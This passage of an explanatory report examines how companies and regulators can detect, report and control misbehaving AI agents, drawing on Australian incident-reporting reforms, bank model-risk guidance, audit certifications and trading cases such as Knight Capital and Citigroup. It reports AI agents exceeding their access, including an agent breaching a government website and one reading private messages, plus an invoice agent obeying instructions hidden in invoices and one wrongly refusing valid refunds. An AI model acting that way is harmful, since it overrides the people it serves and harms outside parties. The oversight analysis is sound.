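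On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says Australia will make AI companies report such incidents immediately, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published text creates no duty and sets no start date. The wording supports EconoTimes' reading for now, because the recommendation quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) is that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting".

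Officials will also consider a stronger recommendation, to make it a criminal offence for developers to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. Albanese has also promised a safety regulator that can impose large fines, and a bill in 2027. If parliament passes the bill, the next company in OpenAI's position will face a forum that can penalise it.

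Services Australia, which had been slow to handle the email, helped carry out the review. The government did not release the findings, so the public can't judge whether the review was hard enough on the agency.

### What a 72-hour rule would have changed

Article 33 of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires an organisation that controls personal data to report a breach of that data to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. An organisation that doesn't have all the facts yet can supply them in stages, which answers Kwon's main reason for waiting.

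If the same time limit had applied to OpenAI from 12 August, its notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before the company wrote. Services Australia would still have waited 57 days from the breach, because the time limit starts only when the company becomes aware of the breach. Under such a rule, a company can gain time by looking less carefully for breaches.

The GDPR would also be unsuitable for most agent incidents of this kind. Its reporting duty covers only personal data and falls on the organisation that controls the data, which in a case like the Medicare breach would be the victim. The company whose agent broke in might not have to report the breach to anyone, even though it was the only party that knew.

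A legal duty to report does not guarantee a prompt report either. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that, under Australia's data breach scheme, Services Australia reported 117 of 165 breaches to the regulator at least 50 days after becoming aware of them. OpenAI's 29 days were shorter than any of those 117 delays.

### When a company counts as aware

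Suppose the contractor's invoice agent gets into a supplier's private files on a Monday, and the log records this immediately. On Tuesday the monitoring software sends an alert to a mailbox that nobody monitors. An engineer opens the alert on Thursday, and a week later a lawyer confirms that the access was a breach.

The European Data Protection Board's guidelines treat an organisation as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. In this example, that would probably be Thursday or Friday. Counting from Monday would treat the company as aware of everything in its logs, most of which nobody reads, while counting from the lawyer's opinion would let the company postpone the deadline by asking for another one.

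Under its own rules, a deployer should start the clock on Tuesday. Otherwise, it would get two extra days for failing to check its mailbox. It would sometimes have to report an alert that turns out to be harmless, but it could avoid most of these reports by allowing a short period for investigation first.

The company should also report the time between an act and the alert about it separately, because no deadline for notices covers that period. In the Medicare case, nearly two-thirds of the 83 days passed before 12 August.

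### What to show before anything goes wrong

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and called staff for an urgent review. It could test this by replaying the June record through the monitor, with an outside assessor watching, to see whether it alerts staff. A company without such an incident can set up its own server that appears to belong to someone else, have an agent make a harmless but forbidden request to it, and measure how long a person takes to respond.

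An ordinary deployer will probably see less than OpenAI, which had developed the model and held the records of its runs. At the time of the hearing, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. The contractor has far fewer runs to search, but it relies on suppliers for part of the record, and a copy that a provider keeps for 30 days would be gone by day 54. Its contracts should require the provider and the agents' supplier to tell it within a fixed time if they notice its agents misbehaving.

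The rule on disclosure should name the person who sends the notice and set a deadline that nobody in legal or public relations can extend alone. OpenAI's timetable in September allowed six business days for incidents that were "ready for disclosure", according to news coverage that an Australian official quoted in the tabled emails. If the company decides when an incident is ready, it can wait as long as it likes and still meet that deadline.

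A first notice can be very short. It should give what the agent did, when, and to which system. It should also state whether the weakness is still open, what the company doesn't know yet, and when the company will write again. The company can rehearse sending a notice with a few of the organisations its agents deal with most, and measure how long a person there takes to reply. An unanswered email shouldn't count as notice, so if nobody has replied within a few hours, someone should phone.

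## Where existing enterprise governance falls short, from bank model-risk guidance to certification

A company that has to prove it can detect and stop a misbehaving agent will often point to governance it already has. Banks have the best claim to this, because US regulators have expected them since 2011 to check their mathematical models formally. Companies in other industries are more likely to show an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report.

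### How banks checked their models from 2011

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued model-risk guidance known as SR 11-7. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks had relied on risk models that were badly wrong, and too few independent people had questioned them.

A typical bank model estimates how likely a loan applicant is to default. It takes in the applicant's income, debts and payment history and produces a percentage, which a loan officer uses to make a decision. For such models, SR 11-7 called for:

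- **An inventory** that states what each model is for and who is responsible for it.
- **Validation** by people who had not built the model. They checked whether its design made sense and whether its predictions matched what later happened.
- **Effective challenge**, meaning criticism from experts with enough incentive, competence and influence to get the model changed.
- **Monitoring** while the model was in use, with a review at least once a year of whether it still worked as intended.

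If a model predicts that 400 of 10,000 borrowers will default within a year and 620 do, the validators have clear evidence against the model, and someone with influence can make the lending department stop using it.

This comes close to accountability in Bovens's sense, because the developers had to explain the model to people who could reject it, and the bank had to explain itself to government examiners. According to *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece in American Banker, the Government Accountability Office even concluded that the guidance was legally a rule.

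### What replaced it in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2 and the OCC calls Bulletin 2026-13. The main ideas survive, but *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, describes several ways the agencies loosened them. The text is now aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion. The agencies put less weight on separating validators from developers, and a bank that ignores the guidance will not face "supervisory criticism" for that alone.

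The agencies also left generative and agentic AI out of scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving" (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). A bank must still control its agents. The footnote that excludes agents from the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* also tells banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management and governance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that agents are subject to the same general expectations as everything else a bank does. Regulators can still act against unsafe practices and violations of law.

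The exclusion therefore matters less legally than it sounds, because even a bank's loan models now fall under guidance that nobody can enforce. But banks lack a shared description of a good check on an agent, so a bank and its examiner may discover only during an examination that they disagree on what one is.

In April the agencies promised to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents, "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described this request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by the end of November. The FDIC published a separate request about how it examines banks' computer systems, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

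By June, examiners were already asking banks about vendors, data access and "kill switches", according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. In October they also asked what keeps agents within their authority and whether the bank can audit the agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026).

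On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for AI and autonomous agents in banking, announced in its *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI in general. The framework has 16 components, from permitted use to internal audit, and four illustrative risk tiers. Unlike the rules for trading software, it is not binding. The OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do and does not expect banks to assess themselves against the framework, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). The OCC (2026) discloses that AI helped prepare the document and that "a human" approved it, but doesn't name the human.

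### Where an agent breaks the 2011 assumptions

A bank might let an AI agent settle card disputes. The agent reads the customer's complaint, looks up the payment, grants or refuses a refund, and writes to the customer.

An inventory worked for credit models because each model took specialists months to build. Agents can be built much faster. Elsayed and Jones (2026) report in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* that some companies have thousands of them, many made by employees who can't program. Both work for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software and so benefits from concern about this problem, but the problem is plausible.

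The inventory also needs an entry for each agent and its permissions, because ten agents can share one model and differ completely in what they can do. In April the agencies excluded simple rule-based software from their definition of a model. In November the OCC warned that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. A bank that lists only software meeting the definition of a model could therefore omit the riskier of the two.

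Validation relies on the bank using the same system it tested. Suppose the bank tries the dispute agent on 500 old cases and finds no serious errors. At the 95% confidence level, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 0.6%. If the agent settles 20,000 disputes a month, that would be about 120 serious errors. Even this estimate holds only until the provider replaces the model, an employee rewords the instructions, or the IT department connects another tool. Steptoe notes that the OCC recognises this limit of testing at a single point in time.

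The bank also can't inspect a model's design if the provider keeps it secret. Banks have long had this problem with credit models, which they often bought without seeing the code. The 2026 guidance accepts that vendors may withhold such details, but still expects a bank to learn what it can about the design and to monitor the model's results.

An agent's results are harder to monitor than a credit model's because its output isn't a single number. A credit model's mistakes eventually become visible when the bank sees whether borrowers repay. But if an agent refuses a valid dispute, the customer may give up, and the bank's records will show a closed case. To find these mistakes, someone has to reopen a sample of refusals and decide them again.

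The agent can also reach the right answer in the wrong way. If it reads a customer's messages to her mortgage adviser to settle a dispute over a $40 pair of shoes, the refund may be correct, and comparing outcomes would not reveal the problem. The OCC suggests that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a "control failure" even when the result looks reasonable, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). To notice such a failure, the bank has to check the agent's steps as well as its decisions.

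A credit model usually leaves time for someone to question its output. A loan officer who sees a 90% default risk for a surgeon with no debts will suspect a typing error. The dispute agent pays the refund itself, so nobody can question its decision first unless the bank adds an approval checkpoint. Effective challenge must therefore happen mostly before launch, when an independent critic can still say that the agent should not pay refunds above $500.

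If the provider replaces the model every two months, the yearly review will cover only one version in six. The bank should instead test the agent whenever its model, instructions or permissions change. It could keep 300 old disputes with known answers and rerun them each time. Staff would only have to read the cases in which the decision or the agent's steps had changed. The bank's contract should require the provider to announce its changes so that the bank knows when to run the tests.

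American Banker's opinion piece adds that SR 11-7 gave each model an owner and a validator, but agents work in networks, where one agent's mistake can become another's input. The criticism is fair, though the 2026 guidance does call for banks to assess how models depend on each other. Still, no one has to answer for the whole chain. If the dispute agent consults a fraud agent from another department and the outcome is wrong, each owner can show that their own agent worked as designed.

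### How much of the old approach carries over

Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for making sure AI systems operate safely. The OCC partly agrees. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), it considers some model-risk principles instructive for agents but allows for changes in how often and how independently a bank tests.

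Much of this carries over to AI agents. Someone who challenges the dispute agent needs expertise, independence and enough standing to get it changed, just like someone who challenges a credit model. Writing down the agent's purpose also helps, especially if the bank states it in terms a tester can check, such as "refunds up to $500 on payments less than 120 days old" rather than "handles disputes." A bank with a good inventory and experienced validators starts well ahead of the furniture retailer.

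Model-risk guidance never had to cover what a model was allowed to do, because a model that produces a percentage can't act by itself. A bank's rules on permissions, stopping an agent and reversing its actions have to come from its security, operations and compliance departments. Model risk management is only one of the OCC's 16 components. The view that existing governance carries over to agents therefore works for a bank's governance as a whole, but it would be a mistake to hand all the agents to the model-risk department and expect the old checks to cover them.

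Supplier checks have the same limit. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says ordinary vendor reviews may not fully address AI risks, because an existing supplier can add an agent to its product without any change to the contract. Yet The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* reports that the agencies have proposed looser guidance on suppliers in general, which would let banks accept some remaining risk where reducing it is impractical. The two positions are compatible if banks check suppliers such as cleaning contractors less and suppliers whose software can move money more, but a bank could also use the looser guidance to do less checking overall.

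Companies in other industries can inventory and validate their models as banks do, but they usually have no examiners to check that work. The furniture retailer could adopt every practice in SR 11-7 and still have no regulator reviewing whether it follows them.

### What ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1 cover

Companies without examiners often pay for an outside opinion. Three kinds are common in discussions of agents, and auditors do different work for each:

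| | What the auditor examines | Period | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's system for managing AI: policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits | Usually three years, with a smaller audit each year | That a particular agent behaves properly |
| SOC 2 report | A service company's controls for security and, if it chooses, availability, accurate processing, confidentiality or privacy | One date (Type 1) or a period, often 3 to 12 months (Type 2) | That the agent's decisions are right, or that a customer has set it up safely |
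| AIUC-1 certificate | Controls specific to agents, together with technical tests of the agent | One year, with new tests at least every quarter | How the agent behaves with another company's data and permissions |

To certify a company under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an auditor checks whether the company has sensible procedures for AI and follows them. The company chooses which activities the certificate covers, so a customer should read the scope statement first. A bank could, for example, certify the team that builds its chatbots and leave out the agent that handles disputes. If the certificate does cover that agent, the auditor will check that the bank assessed the agent's risks but need not try to make the agent misbehave.

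SOC 2 is an accountant's report, though companies often call it a certification. A Type 2 report is stronger than a Type 1 because the auditor tests whether controls worked over several months. For example, the auditor might pick 25 employees who received access to the payment system and check that a manager approved each one. If an agent uses one of those employees' logins, the control can still pass this test because the employee was approved, even though nobody asked whether the agent should have access too.

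AIUC-1 comes closest to testing what an agent does, and its quarterly tests suit agents better than yearly ones. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also sells insurance for agents, launched it in 2025. An insurer loses money if it covers badly controlled agents, so the company has a good reason to make the tests hard. But it also gains customers when more firms pass, and AIUC-1 has a much shorter record than the other two.

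Suppose the firm that supplied the building contractor's invoice agents had passed all three audits. The ISO certificate would have shown that the firm had a process for assessing risks such as prompt injection. The SOC 2 report would have covered the firm's own servers and staff logins. The AIUC-1 tests might have revealed that the agent followed instructions hidden in invoices, and that discovery could have saved the £18,000.

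None of the three would have covered the contractor's shared login or the approval step it never turned on, because both were the contractor's own decisions. A SOC 2 report normally lists the controls that customers have to run themselves, so the contractor could have found a warning there. Vordan similarly claims that certified firms can fail its conditions.

It is also unsettled how long such a certificate should remain valid. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in March 2026. It leaves several questions for research, including when an agent needs continuous checks instead of a single certification, and who may suspend or revoke an approval. Until there are answers, a buyer can ask the supplier which model version the auditor tested, with which tools and permissions, and what has changed since.

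### Access rules written for employees

Access management controls who can open which systems. Most companies give a new employee a login and a set of permissions, change the permissions when she is promoted, and close the account when she leaves. Every few months her manager receives a list of her permissions and confirms that she still needs them.

An agent has no formal start date or manager by default. An employee can create one and delete it within days, before anyone reviews it. Agents often run under their creator's account, as Kiro did at Amazon, and may keep running after the creator has moved to another job.

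Sharing an agent can also share its creator's access. A governance specialist in healthcare told Elsayed and Jones how this could happen with patient records. An employee who may read the records creates an agent, which inherits her permission. She then shares the agent with a colleague, who can use it to read records that the company had decided not to show him. Every login is in order, so a normal access review would not detect the problem.

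A company can prevent this by giving the agent its own identity and checking two sets of permissions for each request:

*what the agent may open now = what the agent is allowed to open AND what the person asking is allowed to open*

If an agent may read patient records and appointment times but the colleague asking it may read only appointment times, the agent can show him only the appointment times. This rule doesn't work for an agent that runs overnight with nobody asking, so its limits have to come from an authorization record that someone made in advance.

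NIST began working on these problems in 2026. In January its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked for information about securing agents, and in February it started an initiative on agent standards. The same month, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorization of agents. The centre asked how existing standards for logins and permissions could identify an agent, limit what it does on someone's behalf, and connect its actions to the person who authorized them.

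These are the right questions, but a concept paper only invites comments on a possible project and contains no requirements that an auditor could test. If a company says its agents' identities are "aligned with NIST", a customer should ask which document it means.

### What is known about actual practice

There is little public evidence about how companies govern their agents, and much of it comes from firms that sell help with agent governance. Elsayed and Jones interviewed 10 specialists and surveyed 370 executives involved in AI governance. Nearly all the specialists said a company first needs an inventory showing which agents exist, who owns them and whether they are active. Some worried about agents without clear owners, which suggests that their own companies lacked a complete inventory.

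The survey asked the executives what they considered critical for trusting an agent's decisions. Of those surveyed, 80.2% rated automatic safeguards that block an agent when it breaks a policy as critical or highly critical, and 76.1% gave audit trails one of those ratings. For human oversight of high-impact decisions, Elsayed and Jones report only the 40% who chose "highly critical" and not the share who chose "critical", so the figures don't show that executives care less about oversight than about audit trails.

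These answers also show what executives want, but not how many companies have a working audit trail. Elsayed and Jones don't say how they found the 370 executives or when they questioned them, so it's unclear which companies the results represent. They recommend "agent cards" that list an agent's owner, permissions and connections, and suggest that governance platforms generate them automatically. The idea is useful, but it is also one their employer could sell as a product.

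An American Banker opinion piece cites a 2026 report from the consultancy Deloitte in which only 21% of companies had a mature model for governing agents, while almost three-quarters planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years. The piece gives neither the sample nor the wording of the question, and "mature" could mean anything from a written policy to tested shutdown controls. Deloitte also advises companies on AI governance. If the companies rated themselves, some of the 21% may have overrated their governance, because a company that has never tested its controls can easily think they work.

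Bank examiners probably have better evidence, since they can ask for documents and compare one bank with another. But supervisors keep the results of individual examinations confidential, so a customer can't find out how her bank answered examiners' questions about its agents, and other companies can't learn from the banks that answered badly.

A company can check its own agent inventory against its model provider's bill. Agents that use a hosted model need an access key, and the bill shows which keys were active. The company can pick 20 active keys at random, find out what uses each one, and look for it in the inventory. If six belong to agents that have no entry or whose listed owner has left, the company has a problem that a certificate would not have revealed. It should then ask whoever pays the bill why they kept paying for agents with no current owner on record.

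## A precedent in algorithmic trading

Unlike a bank's credit model, a trading algorithm acts by itself. It sends orders to a stock exchange, often faster than anyone could read them. The law already states what a firm must have in place before running one. The main US rule dates from 2010 and the EU's detailed rules have applied since 2018, so there has been enough time to see how firms fail under such rules.

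### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. It had changed its order router, the software that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges, to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The programme was due to start on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US markets regulator, the SEC, describes what went wrong. Knight settled with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings.

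The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the part that counted completed trades to determine when Power Peg should stop, and never retested the function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on.

In late July a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. When the market opened, orders with the reused setting switched on Power Peg on the eighth server. Power Peg kept sending orders because its mechanism for stopping no longer worked.

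Only 212 customer orders went through the faulty code, but the router sent millions of orders in response. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million unintended trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Its final loss was over $460 million.

Knight could have caught the mistake before the market opened at 9.30. From about 8 a.m. its systems sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff did not usually read them, and nobody acted on them before trading began.

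Senior staff noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened, so they spent most of the 45 minutes working out what to do. The account holding the position had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit and the monitoring screen did not display it. Technicians looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg on those servers too.

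Knight had no rule on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. With such a rule, somebody could have stopped the router first and looked for the cause afterwards. The SEC also noted that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a control could have caught 212 orders turning into millions, even if nobody knew what Power Peg was.

### The Market Access Rule and the chief executive's signature

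Knight was already violating the SEC's Market Access Rule before the router failed. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from July 2011. The rule covers brokers because they have direct access to exchanges and their customers trade through them.

The Market Access Rule requires a broker to have controls reasonably designed to stop orders from reaching the market if they are clearly wrong or would take a customer or the firm over a preset financial limit. According to DFIN (2026), a vendor of compliance software, the broker must keep these controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't leave them to a customer. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule (Federal Register, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, 2010).

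In an earlier review, Knight's compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. The written description of the controls was also incomplete and omitted one trading desk until July 2012.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed a certificate stating that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. It should have said that the controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error he had not noticed, but still treated it as a violation. A firm can have a process for checking its controls and still have controls that don't work. Better wording would not have stopped Power Peg, but a chief executive who has to vouch for the controls has more reason to ask how anybody knows they work.

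Knight had an earlier incident in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider, as it should have, whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

In its first case under the Market Access Rule, the SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million. The fine was only slightly more than Knight's average loss per minute during the incident, so the total loss was by far the greater punishment.

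### What the EU requires before an algorithm trades

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is much more specific. Someone designated by senior management must authorise each trading algorithm, and every substantial update to it, before the firm uses it. The firm must record what changed, when, who changed it and who approved the change. It remains "fully responsible" for meeting these duties even if it buys the software from a supplier.

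The firm must test the algorithm away from its live systems and set limits in advance on the value and number of orders. While the algorithm is trading, software must block orders that are unusually large or outside set prices. It must also disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions and keep it off until a designated employee turns it back on. A limit like this could have stopped Power Peg after perhaps a few hundred orders.

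The European Commission also requires "kill functionality", which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at exchanges. This would not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have had to deal with the shares it had already bought and sold.

To cancel the right orders, the firm must be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each one, as well as the trader, trading desk or client behind it. Companies usually keep such records for investigations, but a trading firm also needs them to stop the algorithm. The building contractor whose two agents shared a login could not have told from the login which agent was changing bank details, and might have had to shut down both.

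The trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk team that does not report to that trader must both monitor the trading in real time. Their systems must produce alerts within five seconds. Regulators and exchanges must be able to reach the monitoring staff at all times, and the firm has to test its emergency contacts, including outside trading hours. OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to a mailbox that staff checked once a day, which is the kind of weakness such a test should find.

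Once a year the firm's risk managers must write a report assessing its algorithms, controls and lines of accountability. Internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm has to fix any deficiencies. The firm must also test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

The rules do not mention AI. In February 2026, ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, published a briefing on how authorities should apply them (ESMA, 2026). The briefing is not binding, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence on their algorithms in the yearly assessment, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that trading can still count as algorithmic when people intervene, as long as an algorithm decides any detail of the order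 other than where to send it. A firm therefore can't avoid the rules just by having someone approve its orders.

### Citigroup's $444 billion mistake

Citigroup's London brokerage had many of these controls, and it was subject to similar rules because the UK had kept much of the EU's financial law. On 2 May 2022, one of its traders meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for units of a share index instead of the one for dollars, creating a basket of sell orders worth $444 billion.

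Two UK regulators investigated, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) shows that the trader checked the amount. But the price data for that field was missing, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right to a trader expecting to sell $58 million worth.

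A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which a trader could not override. The trader dismissed the others with one click. A warning about the total value was at the bottom of the list, but it showed only that the software could not find the value, because of the missing data. A final window did show about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

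This was careless, but Citigroup had made it easy. After an incident in 2020, a trader had explained that the warning window often appeared because of problems with market data and price limits. People learn to dismiss warnings that are usually harmless, as users of AI agents do with approval requests.

The automatic controls did much better:

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
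|---|---|---|
| The trader created them by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended them during the sale | 242 | $163 billion |
| Citigroup sold some of the shares | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The selling algorithm also worked as intended. It was spreading the sale over the rest of the day, which gave the trader time to find the mistake. Even so, Citigroup sold about 24 times as much as the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

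Two teams should have raised the alarm. The system produced 284 alerts about very large orders within seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The desk covering for that team did not pass the alerts on. It was busy answering clients' questions about the falling market and phoning other desks to find the cause. The second team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

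The trader found the mistake without either team's help, about ten minutes into the sale, and needed several attempts to cancel the orders. The sale lasted just under 14 minutes.

The most important missing control was a hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. The same block in London would have stopped the entire order. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, Citigroup staff also weakened a control that suspended sales of a share once its price had moved by 5%. They raised the threshold to 15% and did not review it until after the incident.

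The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's controls since 2018, and in August 2020 the firm's internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring how traders overrode warnings in this system. In January 2021 the trading business asked the technology team to switch off some redundant checks, and a software bug also switched off several others. In May, Citigroup sent more than a million orders for a single share. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup's own monitoring missed it because the control that should have raised the alarm was off.

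The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's action was its first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA.

Published cases like these can't show how often the required controls work, because regulators rarely fine a firm that blocks a bad order in time. But the Citigroup case does show how different controls performed on the same mistake. Hard limits stopped more than half of the order before it reached the market, while the warnings and the two monitoring teams stopped none of it.

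### Which duties carry over to AI agents

Trading algorithms are easier to control than most AI agents. They only buy and sell, and every order has a price and a quantity, so a firm can write its limits as numbers. Exchanges keep their own records of the orders and can refuse them. A regulator can demand an explanation afterwards.

The furniture retailer's agent writes to customers, interprets the returns policy and pays refunds. No numerical limit can detect a polite email that misinforms a customer about her rights. No exchange receives a copy of the email, and no regulator routinely checks the agent's work.

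None of these differences affects the duty to have a named person authorise each launch and update. For an agent, an update has to include changes to its instructions, tools and permissions, even if the software stays the same. The retailer's manager switched on an agent without testing the new wording of the returns policy. Under a rule like the EU's, a named person would have had to approve that change. If the provider replaces the model without asking, the retailer can't approve the change in advance, but it can retest the agent and decide whether to keep using it.

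Companies can also copy the requirement to link every action to an algorithm and a person, which takes much less work than working out who used a shared login after a theft.

A company can set similar numerical limits on any agent action it can count, such as payments, deletions or emails. Citigroup's mistake shows that a company needs a limit on the total as well as on each item. With only a €200 limit on each refund, the retailer's agent could still pay out €200,000 in a thousand refunds.

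Limits on repetition are particularly useful because they require no judgement about content. If the contractor's suppliers change their bank details about twice a month, software could disable the agent if the agent tries to make a third change in one day. The contractor could also compare the agent's inputs with its outputs, as the SEC suggested for Knight's router. That comparison would reveal an error if forty invoices arrived and the agent tried to make sixty payments.

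Neither check would have prevented the £18,000 theft, which took one false invoice and one payment. Companies still need approval checkpoints for actions like that.

To build a kill switch for its agents, a company first needs a single point, like the exchange, that every action has to pass through. It could route all tool calls through one gateway that enforces the limits, holds back unfinished work and keeps a record. This works only if the agent has no other way to act, such as the forgotten token at PocketOS.

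Stopping many office agents is at least less harmful than stopping a trading system. A trading firm that disconnects midday may be stuck with shares whose price is falling, but the contractor's suppliers would hardly notice if their payments arrived an hour late. The contractor can therefore let any employee on duty pause the agents at the first sign of trouble, without first finding the cause or asking a manager.

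Testing practices carry over less well to AI agents. Knight could have reproduced its failure by sending one suitable order to the eighth server, because the same code would do the same thing each time. An AI agent is less predictable, so a company has to repeat each test and report how often the agent failed. It should also test its agents together. An outside reviewer found that Citigroup had tested its trading systems one by one and never followed an order through all of them. A company that tests an accounts-payable agent and a payment agent separately would miss a mistake in the handoff between them.

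Slow alerts were not the main problem at either firm. Knight's first email arrived almost an hour and a half before trading began, and Citigroup's alerts appeared within seconds. A company with AI agents would gain more from specifying who must respond to each alert, and what they may do without asking, than from copying the five-second alert requirement. It should then send a test alert while that person is on holiday to check that someone still responds.

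A yearly assessment is too infrequent for most AI agents, but the chief executive's signature is still worth having if the certificate lists what the company tested and how many attempts got past the controls. A company that certifies only that it has "processes" for governing its agents would repeat Knight's error.

Most companies have no equivalent of the supervisor. A supervisor can't always prevent failures, as the Citigroup incident showed after years of criticism from the PRA. But because the SEC, FCA and PRA could demand records, anyone can now read which server Knight's technician missed and who was on leave at Citigroup. Amazon has not published comparable details about Kiro.

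Trading firms also have a reason to control their algorithms even without a regulator watching, because they often lose money when one goes wrong. The furniture retailer, by contrast, saved money on each of the 400 refunds its agent wrongly refused. A company in that position has much less reason to look for the mistake, so its customers need someone else who can demand the records.
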